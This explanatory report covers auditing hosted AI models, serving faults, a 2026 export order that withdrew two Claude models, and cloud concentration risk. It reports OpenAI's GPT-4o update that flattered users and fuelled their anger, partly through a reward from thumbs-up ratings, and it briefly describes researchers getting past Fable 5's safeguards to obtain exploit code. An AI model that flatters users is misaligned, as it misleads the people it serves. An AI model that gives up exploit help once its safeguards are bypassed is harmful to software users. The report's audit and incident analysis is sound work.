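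*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduces a check that does not need questions with known answers. The auditor sends the same prompts to the hosted model and to a reference copy, such as one running the weights Meta publishes for its Llama models. Models choose their words partly at random, so two sets of answers will differ even if they come from the same model. The auditor must therefore test whether they differ by more than chance would explain.

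To compare two answers to the same prompt, the auditor lines them up and counts the positions where they have the same token, meaning a word or part of a word. The distance between the collections, an estimate of what statisticians call the maximum mean discrepancy, is

D = R + H − 2B

where R is the average number of matches between two reference answers, H is the average between two hosted answers, and B is the average when one answer comes from each collection. If both collections come from the same model, the three averages should be nearly equal and D should be close to zero.

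The auditor then mixes all the answers, divides them at random into two new groups of the original sizes, and calculates D again, repeating this many times. The p-value is the share of random divisions that give a D at least as large as the real one. A small p-value means that chance would seldom produce such a large difference.

Suppose a prompt asks when a claimant must reply, and every answer is either "reply by Friday" or "reply by Monday". Two answers have three matching words if they name the same day and two if they name different days. The auditor collects four answers from each model.

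| | Partial difference | Complete difference |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | 3 Friday, 1 Monday | 4 Friday |
| Hosted answers | 1 Friday, 3 Monday | 4 Monday |
| R | 2.5 | 3 |
| H | 2.5 | 3 |
| B | 2.375 | 2 |
| Distance D | 0.25 | 2 |
| Divisions with a distance at least as large | 34 of 70 | 2 of 70 |
| p-value | 0.49 | 0.03 |

There are 70 ways to divide eight answers into two groups of four. Nearly half of them produce a distance of 0.25 or more, so the partial difference could easily be luck. Only two produce a distance of 2, so the complete difference has a p-value of 2/70, or about 0.03, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. The hosted model could still be different in the partial case, but the auditor would need more answers to find out.

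Gao and colleagues tested the method on models they had altered themselves. With 25 prompts, an average of ten answers to each, and false alarms held to 5 per cent, it detected compression and watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern in the text) with a median success rate of 77.4 per cent. It also detected light fine-tuning more than half the time, but was much weaker at detecting 16-bit precision, the mildest compression they tried.

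### Eleven of 31 commercial endpoints

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints, each an address where a company offered one of four Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed significantly from those of Meta's published weights, even though the researchers accepted either full or 16-bit precision as genuine. Amazon Bedrock failed at least one test for three of its four models, and the AI company Perplexity failed every test. Microsoft's Azure and Together AI passed all of theirs. The paper discloses that Percy Liang, a coauthor, co-founded Together AI.

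Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of the smaller Llama 3 model differed from Meta's about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed optimisations that could change a model's answers.

A failed test does not show what caused a difference or whether the answers were worse. On programming tasks, the distance between two services accounted for only about 39 per cent of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. But a customer who relied on Meta's published test results would have been relying on tests of a model that was not quite the same as the one Bedrock was serving.

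OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the weights of their frontier models, which also makes changes harder to detect. A customer can compare today's answers with earlier ones if it saved enough of them. It can also compare the same model on two clouds, but a difference would not show which cloud was at fault.

### Later work on substituted models

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers how a dishonest provider can make detection harder, either by using the genuine model only for questions it recognises as tests or by randomly mixing that model's answers with those of a cheaper one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied model equality testing to three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. The models that one service sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave answers that differed from the official models' on both a mathematics and a science benchmark.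 The paper warns that passing such a test would not prove a service faithful, because the result applies only to the questions in the sample.

*API-TAIL* (2026) focuses on providers that substitute a cheaper model for a small share of requests. The auditor runs the real model separately and calculates how likely it would have been to write each answer, which requires the real model's weights. Honest services also differ in their randomness settings, default prompts and software, usually without documenting it, so an auditor who compares a service with only one reference setup can mistake these differences for fraud.

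Monitoring has also become much cheaper. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) request a single token and record its log probability, a measure of the probability the model assigned to it. Averaging this value over repeated requests can reveal a single step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. This works only if the provider discloses log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* also uses the first token of each answer, but needs only an ordinary user's access.

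The hyperscalers have more to lose from fraud than an obscure reseller does, so their customers probably have more reason to worry about undisclosed optimisation and ordinary mistakes than about fraud.

### Anthropic's three serving faults

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude had become worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the problem to three overlapping faults in the systems that serve its models. The company said it never reduces quality because of demand or server load.

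From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8 per cent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company distributed work among its servers made the error far more common. It affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had repeated trouble while others had none. About 30 per cent of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

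Customers of the cloud platforms were much less exposed. On Amazon Bedrock, the share of Sonnet 4 requests sent to the wrong servers peaked at 0.18 per cent. On Google's cloud, it was less than 0.0004 per cent of requests.

The other two faults began on 25 August and did not reach either cloud platform. One was a configuration error on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally made very unlikely tokens seem likely, which put Thai or Chinese characters in English answers and mistakes in code. The other came from a software update that exposed a hidden bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. The bug sometimes removed the most probable next token from consideration. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

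Pinning a model version would not have prevented these faults, because they were in the serving systems. Test results for Sonnet 4 from one service were therefore not fully reliable for another, even though the model name was the same. In this case the difference favoured customers who had bought through a cloud supplier, but no one could have predicted that from a cloud security assessment.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults, partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes", according to a passage quoted in Willison's *Anthropic* (2025). A test that scores only the final result can miss an error that the model corrects along the way. Each fault also caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints seemed contradictory. When complaints jumped on 29 August, engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's change. Anthropic's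 *Model output quality* (2025), a public incident notice, described two of the faults on 9 September, five weeks after the routing error began.

Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. Anthropic limits how and when its engineers can read customers' conversations, especially those that nobody has submitted as feedback, so the engineers could not examine many of the bad answers they needed to reproduce the faults. A security reviewer would rightly count those limits in Anthropic's favour, but the limits also make the company more dependent on customers to report problems and supply examples. Anthropic has since promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous tests on the systems customers use.

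### OpenAI's flattering update

A deliberate change by OpenAI made GPT-4o sycophantic in April 2025. The company had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT since its launch in May 2024, all under the same name. It finished releasing another on 25 April. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

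OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One used users' thumbs-up ratings as a reward, which can favour agreeable answers. Results from the standard evaluations and a small user trial looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for flattery and decided to go ahead. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

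OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had recognised the problem within a few days, while Anthropic's routing error lasted about a month. The flattery was present throughout the new version, whereas the routing error at first affected less than 1% of requests.

Using a dated version would have protected a developer against OpenAI's update but not against Anthropic's faults. In both cases the company's tests looked satisfactory while the service was getting worse. A duty to report harmful changes, such as the one in GSA's contract clause, would not have helped until the company recognised the harm.

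### What a customer can detect alone

A basic audit costs very little. On the most expensive endpoint that Gao and colleagues tested, an audit cost between $0.14 and $0.93, depending on the task. Running the $0.93 audit every week would have cost about $48 a year at 2024 prices. Auditing a frontier model that reasons at length will cost more, and staff also have to prepare the prompts and investigate failures.

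Such a check can reveal a replacement model, heavy compression or a marked change in style, but it is much less useful for detecting rare faults. The table applies the rates from Anthropic's routing error to an audit of 250 requests, the number Gao and colleagues used in their test with 25 prompts.

| Share of requests affected | Source of the rate | Expected number in 250 requests | Chance of at least one |
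|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | Worst hour for Sonnet 4 | 40 | Almost 100% |
| 0.8% | Sonnet 4 in early August | 2 | 87% |
| 0.18% | Peak on Amazon Bedrock | 0.45 | 36% |
| 0.0004% | Upper limit on Google's cloud | 0.001 | 0.1% |

These figures assume that the fault affects each request independently, but the real fault tended to affect the same users repeatedly. A single affected answer would also rarely make a statistical test fail. A benefits agency is more likely to find a rare fault by recording the errors its caseworkers correct, because caseworkers see far more answers than any audit would collect.

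Random prompts are also a poor way to find a filter that reacts to particular subjects. Fable 5's hidden restriction affected a tiny share of all traffic, but a company that trains AI models could have encountered it every day. Test prompts should therefore include the customer's unusual cases.

The customer needs the provider's help to learn why the answers changed, because only the provider can say which weights, precision, filters and server handled a request. The cheapest monitoring may also require the provider to disclose log probabilities. In principle, a provider could supply a mathematical proof that it ran the promised model, but Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 method that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image model. For now, a customer can ask for a log of changes and a record of the exact configuration behind each answer. It should also keep failed answers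 and the time of each request, because the provider's engineers may have no other examples to work from.

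## The June 2026 order that withdrew two Anthropic models

A government decision can cost a customer access to a model in an evening, however carefully the customer monitors it. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied export controls, which restrict what American companies may send abroad, to Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from all customers worldwide, including those who had bought them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. General access to Fable 5 resumed from 1 July.

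### Three days on the market

Anthropic had released both models on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. AWS (2026) offered Fable 5 through Bedrock and through a version of Anthropic's own platform that Anthropic operates and Amazon bills for.

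The order arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time on the Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason for the restriction. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, and the ban covered its own foreign employees, so it turned both models off for everyone.

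Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of the report and issued the order. Anthropic then tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. RANE's *U.S. Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026) says the White House was reportedly worried about China's access.

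On 26 June Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, in a letter quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Fable 5 stayed offline until Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. By Spencer Fane's count, the models had been offline for 18 days.

### What cloud customers received

Amazon's customers learned of the withdrawal from a short status notice. The monitoring site IsDown copied the notice in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) and classed the incident as "minor". AWS wrote that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" for all users in all regions. Other models, including the older Claude Opus 4.8, were still available, and AWS referred customers to Anthropic's statement for details. AWS did not mention that Amazon's own researchers had found the bypass.

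Customers could not have had much warning, because Anthropic had so little itself. The only substitutes offered were the other models in the catalogue. Anthropic apologised for the disruption, but neither its statement nor the AWS notice mentioned compensation. Some large customers may have been entitled to more than this, because they negotiate their own terms. Customers who paid by usage stopped paying for Fable 5.

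Google's and Microsoft's customers lost the models too, because Anthropic turned them off for all its customers. Anthropic later promised to re-enable them on its own services first, then on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds "as quickly as possible". The wait on Amazon's Bedrock was short, and the Japanese technology company Classmethod had Fable 5 running there on 1 July, according to its *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

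GSA's contract clause on model changes came into force four months later. It would have helped little had it been in force at the time, because the "reasonable efforts" it requires of contractors cannot include supplying a model in a way that violates an export order.

Customers also got back a slightly different product. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time, but flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. Anthropic sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8 and tells the user, so a customer who relies on Fable 5 for programming may now be using two models. *Fable's Return and Fallout* mentions complaints of worse performance within days of the return. Complaints alone are weak evidence of a general decline, but an agency that had tested Fable 5 on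 code before 12 June had reason to repeat the test.

### Whether using a hosted model counts as an export

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security, but had never used one for an AI model.

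*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, sets out the two legal grounds for the order. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation about goods that foreign military intelligence services might obtain. It concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, whereas Lutnick's order covered foreigners of every nationality.

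The harder legal question is whether answering a question typed by someone abroad counts as an export. The Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the customer receives no underlying technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked that power.

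According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce might reply that access could amount to handing over the technology, because a foreign laboratory can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. The essay argues that this is unconvincing because people can also work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the export rules do not treat showing the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

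One customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. If Commerce's reading is correct, any company whose foreign staff use an American model through the cloud could be in Legion's position.

### The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude

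Anthropic was already in a dispute with another part of the government, the Pentagon. It had held a Pentagon contract since July 2025, and its terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who leads the Pentagon, called for AI contracts to permit "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and the company refused.

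Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws its account of the next steps from the court's opinion. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems presented a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days (by 2 September) at the latest. The administration also told federal agencies to stop using them. In June, Nextgov/FCW reported that parts of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, had lost access to Mythos 5 amid the dispute.

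The Pentagon had relied on two separate legal designations, so Anthropic challenged them in two courts, with opposite results. Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026) reports that in August a federal judge in Northern California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a national security risk that the law covers. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the ruling supports restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work. Anthropic disagreed with the ruling and was considering a further appeal.

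After the ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. That would be simpler than proving that no employee used Claude on a defence project. The trade association CCIA objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the court had widened what counts as a supply chain risk and added to contractors' uncertainty.

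### Why approval of the host gave no protection

Neither dispute involved a fault in the cloud. Bedrock was as secure on 13 June as on 11 June, and every finding in a customer's review of it remained true, but the review did not cover whether a particular model would stay legal to use. A customer who had signed with two cloud suppliers as a precaution was no better protected, because both suppliers needed Anthropic's permission to offer the same model.

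A cloud catalogue can also mislead buyers about which models they may use. In September, the month of the appeals court's ruling, Amazon added a newer model to GovCloud (AWS, *Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's new frontier model is now available*, 2026). Anthropic's head of public sector had said that any agency requiring FedRAMP High could use that model. This reasonably described the security certification, but a defence contractor who took it as permission to use Claude on Pentagon work could have broken the department's rules. The single box that selects every model on GovCloud does not distinguish between civilian and military projects.

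Distrust can pass to new models just as trust can. Hegseth made the determination about Claude in March, three months before Mythos 5 came out. A civilian agency could accept a new Claude model because someone had approved its host, while parts of the NSA lost one because of a quarrel with its developer, and neither outcome required anyone to examine the model.

### What a customer must test before switching

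Buying through a hosting platform is an advantage when a model is withdrawn. Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's models were still available, and a customer could switch to either under the same contract, perhaps by changing one name in its software. A customer that had bought directly from a single developer might have needed a new supplier. The platform is especially useful to the Pentagon's contractors, who need a different developer altogether.

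The other steps take longer than changing the name. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised customers to check their own policies and validation procedures, promises to clients, limits on data handling, and industry rules before sending work to another model. It also told them to look for forgotten connections. Some software adopts the newest model automatically, so a company could have been using Fable 5 without deciding to.

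Suppose a benefits agency had moved its case-handling agent from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 on Bedrock on 10 June. When the order withdrew Fable 5, the agency could have returned to Opus 4.8 or tried GPT-5.5.

| What the agency must check | Return to Opus 4.8 | Move to GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting security | Earlier findings hold if the service and region are the same | Earlier findings hold if the service and region are the same |
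| Data terms | Return to the earlier terms, without the 30-day retention that Anthropic required for Fable 5 | Read the terms for OpenAI's models |
| Accuracy on case files | Use the old results if the task has not changed | Test again |
| Instructions and tools | Restore the saved versions | Adapt them, then test with the agent's permissions |
| Promises to others | Confirm that no agreement requires Fable 5 | Confirm that OpenAI's models are acceptable |

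The agency's safest substitute was the model it had just stopped using, provided it had kept the old instructions and test results. That model was still available because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. If the government had withdrawn a model after a year, the developer might already have retired its predecessor. The June case therefore probably understates the damage such an order could do.

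Testing an unfamiliar substitute could easily have taken longer than the interruption. GSA's clause provides 30 days for evaluating a major new version, and Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 days. If an agency had used the full 30 days to assess GPT-5.5, Fable 5 would have returned before it finished, with a new classifier that also needed testing. During the assessment, the agency's caseworkers would have had to do the agent's work themselves. Most customers could not have moved to OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.6, either, because it was still in restricted preview when the controls ended.

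### The security case and the charge of licensing

The government's case starts from Anthropic's own statements about the models. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 more effective than any other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and the version on general sale differs only in having safeguards. If someone finds a way past those safeguards, attackers could use it the same day, and publishing a detailed explanation of the method would help them. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". According to S&P Global (2026), he would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House.

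Mayer Brown has doubts about the law but accepts that public evidence of the models' reported offensive abilities supports the finding of risk. In response to the order, Anthropic strengthened the safeguards in under three weeks and promised the government earlier access to future models, and it is now working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to score the severity of jailbreaks.

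It is less clear that the danger justified a worldwide shutdown at 90 minutes' notice. Anthropic says government testers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". This is the company's account of their opinion, but the government has published no technical finding that contradicts it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that losing the models had weakened allies' cyber defences. Kessler confirmed that no other department had reviewed the order, and said the law did not require such a review.

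Critics mostly accept that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued the same month for such a power, provided it was based on outside assessment and protected against arbitrary decisions. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, contrasts that proposal with the "standardless export letter" Anthropic got. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the government increasingly makes policy through private letters to single companies.

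By October, debate had shifted to the system that seemed to be emerging. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions* in the legal publication Lawfare, called it a "de facto" licensing system and asked which models the unpublished testing framework covers. Conner had made the fuller argument in August, in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. No single step creates a licence requirement, Conner wrote, but OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic by the time it agreed, two weeks later, to hold back GPT-5.6. Conner conceded that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but worried that a president could secretly use the same power to favour a political ally or a company the president's family had invested in. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already reached a similar conclusion about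 licensing in June.

In its defence, the administration can cite its executive order, which rules out mandatory licensing, and say that OpenAI agreed to a request. Kessler weakened that defence by telling the committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary route. "Licensing in practice" seems a fair description for the releases of June 2026, but it is harder to say whether it fits later ones while the framework remains secret.

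An open licensing system might suit cloud customers better than the June order did, because the government would decide on a model before its launch, when no one has built a service on it yet. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Under that proposal, customers on every cloud would still lose a restricted model at the same time, but they could read the reasons and decide whether a substitute was worth testing.

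## The Amazon outage of October 2025 and the response of financial supervisors

On 20 October 2025 a fault at AWS disrupted work in one group of data centres, regardless of which AI model the customer used. The June order, by contrast, removed two models from every cloud but left the clouds running. Failures that affect many users at once because of a shared cause are called correlated failures. Concentration risk arises when many organisations depend on the same few suppliers. Trust inheritance probably adds to this risk, because an approved supplier is the easiest place for each customer to put its AI work.

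Financial supervisors in the EU and the UK now oversee the largest cloud companies directly. Their new powers mainly concern whether a service stays available, and banks are still largely left to judge for themselves whether a replacement model suits its task.

### An empty address record

AWS divides its cloud into regions, each with its own data centres. The fault began in Northern Virginia, which InfoQ (2025) calls the company's most popular region. It affected DynamoDB, a database service that customers use and many of Amazon's other services rely on.

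Software finds DynamoDB through DNS, which turns a name into the numerical addresses of machines. These addresses change constantly, so AWS automates the updates. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains that one program, the Planner, regularly draws up a new plan listing the machines to use, and another, the Enactor, applies the plans. For safety, AWS runs independent copies of the Enactor in three locations.

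Shortly before midnight Pacific time on 19 October, two of those copies interfered with each other:

1. One copy confirmed that its plan was newer than the one in force, then ran into unusually long delays while applying it.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and another copy quickly applied one of them.
3. The slow copy, relying on a check that was now out of date, wrote its old plan over the new one at DynamoDB's main address for the region.
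4. The fast copy began its routine clean-up and deleted the old plan, which was now the one in use.

That emptied DynamoDB's address record and left the system in an inconsistent state in which no copy could apply a new plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand. Programmers call this a race condition, because the fault appears only when two processes happen to run in a particular order.

### How the outage came to last fourteen hours

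Engineers found the cause within 50 minutes and had restored the addresses by 2:25 am. The outage would have lasted less than three hours if DynamoDB had been the only service affected.

EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers, uses the DynamoDB database when it checks on the physical machines that host them. Each machine has a lease that EC2's management system must keep renewing. Leases expired while DynamoDB was unreachable, and EC2 could not start new servers on those machines. When DynamoDB returned, the system tried to renew so many leases that the attempts timed out before finishing, and the retries added to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this situation. Engineers eventually reduced the incoming work and restarted parts of the system, which restored the leases by 5:28 am.

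EC2 could then start servers again, but a backlog of network settings left some of them without a working connection. Automatic health checks treated the delays as equipment failures and took healthy capacity out of service. Engineers turned off these automatic removals at 9:36 am.

| Service | What went wrong | Pacific time, 19–20 October | British time, 20 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB | New connections to the database failed | 11:48 pm–2:40 am | 7:48–10:40 am |
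| EC2 | New servers failed to start or to connect | 11:48 pm–1:50 pm | 7:48 am–9:50 pm |
| Network Load Balancer, which spreads traffic among servers | Some connections failed | 5:30 am–2:09 pm | 1:30–10:09 pm |
| Lambda, which runs short programs on demand | Errors and delays, with partial recovery in between | 11:51 pm–2:15 pm | 7:51 am–10:15 pm |
| Amazon Connect, which runs call centres | Calls and chats failed, with partial recovery in between | 11:56 pm–1:20 pm | 7:56 am–9:20 pm |

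AWS dates the end of the event to 2:20 pm, about fourteen and a half hours after it began, while Amazon (2025) reported at the time that all services were back to normal by 3:01 pm. Some customers of Redshift, a service for analysing large amounts of data, waited until 4:05 the next morning for service to recover. Servers that were already running when the fault began stayed healthy, so a customer with a simple, steady system could have been affected much less than one that constantly started new servers.

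The outage also affected other regions, where some customers could not sign in to AWS's management pages. Redshift users in every region who logged in with a common type of account could not run queries for about an hour and a half, because a defect made the service check their details in Virginia. Another reason the effects spread is that even global applications often keep their login systems or essential records in Virginia, according to Ookla, a company that measures internet performance, quoted in *A single point of failure triggered the Amazon outage affecting millions*.

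The same region had failed before. AWS (2021) describes a disruption involving its internal network in December 2021, and AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Data Streams Service Event* describes another disruption that lasted nearly seven hours in July 2024.

### Banks, call centres and AI products

Amazon does not name any customers in its account of the outage. The law firm Morrison Foerster writes in *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* that the outage affected numerous financial firms and showed how deeply the UK's financial sector depends on a few suppliers. heise online reports in *AWS Outage* (2025) that the outage crippled many internet services and disrupted the sleep of people with connected mattresses.

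The failure of Amazon Connect better shows what a bank or public office could have experienced. Callers heard busy tones, error messages or silence, and some staff could not sign in to take calls. In Britain the trouble started just before most offices opened on a Monday and continued until late evening.

AWS does not mention Bedrock or any AI model in its summary, but refers customers to a separate event history for the full list of affected services. An AI product could have failed even if its model was working. The benefits agency's agent, for example, might need a temporary login credential, a Lambda program to fetch the claimant's letter and a DynamoDB table to find the case. All three services had errors in Virginia during the first hour and a half. An agency that had tested only the model's answers would not have discovered that its agent depended on these services, so in this case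 reviewing the hosting service is more useful than reviewing the model.

### How much work depends on three companies

| What the figure measures | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of the UK cloud market | 2022 | AWS 40%, Microsoft 25%, Google 16% |
| Top three suppliers' share of the cloud providers that UK financial firms named in an AI survey | 2024 | 73% |
| Top three suppliers' share of the model providers named in the same survey | 2024 | 44% |
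| Financial companies in a global survey served by the top three clouds | 2026 | More than 80% |
| UK public bodies that spend money on hyperscale cloud | 2023/24 | 95% |

The market shares come from Tech Monitor, and the 2024 survey is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). The global figure comes from Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), which also found that 76 per cent of financial companies used OpenAI's models, 57 per cent Google's and 35 per cent Anthropic's. These shares add up to more than 100 per cent because many companies use models from several developers.

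None of these figures measures how much sensitive AI work the hyperscalers host. A council that stores planning documents on Azure counts towards the 95 per cent even if it has never used a chatbot.

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct, come closer in the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Firms rated about 7 per cent of their AI systems as highly important to the business. Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026) reports that outside suppliers provided 53 per cent of these systems, up from 35 per cent in 2024. This measures dependence on outside suppliers for important AI work, whether the supplier is Amazon or a small software company. Ten firms accounted for 43 per cent of all reported systems, so the average reflects large institutions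 more than a typical building society.

The UK public sector's dependence on the cloud is easier to document. *Britain's US cloud habit is now a billion-pound risk* (Stan, 2026) cites research by Computer Weekly on more than 1,100 central and local government organisations. Of these, 95 per cent depend on hyperscalers, or 99 per cent if software that runs on hyperscalers' clouds is included. Hyperscalers and their resellers received £9.9 billion of the £17.7 billion that public bodies spent with major technology suppliers.

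That sum probably overstates cloud use alone. A government blog post, *Improving public sector spending with the cloud cost data solution* (2025), puts public spending on cloud services at just over £1 billion a year. Much of the difference may be spending on ordinary software, which Microsoft and the resellers also sell.

Computer Weekly's *Data dive* also examined the email systems of 19 government departments and 10 councils, and warned of "black box" gateways that the organisations' own IT staff cannot see into. According to Computer Weekly, Scottish police forces that use Microsoft 365 do not know which countries may hold their data, and Microsoft would not tell them. A cloud review is supposed to establish data location, among other things. If one of these forces applied its earlier finding on location to a new AI model, it would still not know which countries may hold its data.

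The UK's competition authority has found that AWS and Microsoft have entrenched market power, but it chose voluntary commitments over binding rules. Supervision of the risk has progressed most in finance.

### The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms in the EU since January 2025, requires a bank to keep a register of its agreements with technology suppliers. Before signing an agreement for a critical or important function, the bank must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the bank already depends on that supplier or a closely connected one. It must also weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives, such as using different suppliers.

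In the next stage, three EU authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, use the firms' registers to find suppliers that matter to the entire sector. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* explains that the authorities can then examine these companies' governance, risk management and resilience. They designated 19 companies as critical on 18 November 2025, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025). The announcement came four weeks after the Amazon outage, but it was not a reaction to that one event, because the law and the registers were already in place. Insurance Journal's *Amazon, Google Named by EU Among ‘Critical’ Tech Providers for Finance Industry* (2025) noted that regulators had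 long worried about an outage at a supplier that many banks use.

DORA requires banks to assess concentration risk before signing a contract, but a bank that adds GPT-6 Astra to work it already does on Bedrock may become more dependent on Amazon without signing a new one. DORA also requires regular reviews of existing suppliers, which should eventually catch the change. A bank that uses Claude and GPT-6 Astra through the same Amazon account could lose access to both in an Amazon outage, though it might think that using two developers has spread its risk.

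### The UK's critical third parties

The UK created a similar regime in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, which lets financial authorities directly oversee "critical third parties", suppliers that many firms depend on. The Treasury decides which suppliers qualify, generally on the regulators' recommendation and after consulting the supplier. The regulators are the Bank of England, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers. Their detailed rules took effect on 1 January 2025 but bind a supplier only once the Treasury has designated it, and for more than a year the Treasury designated none.

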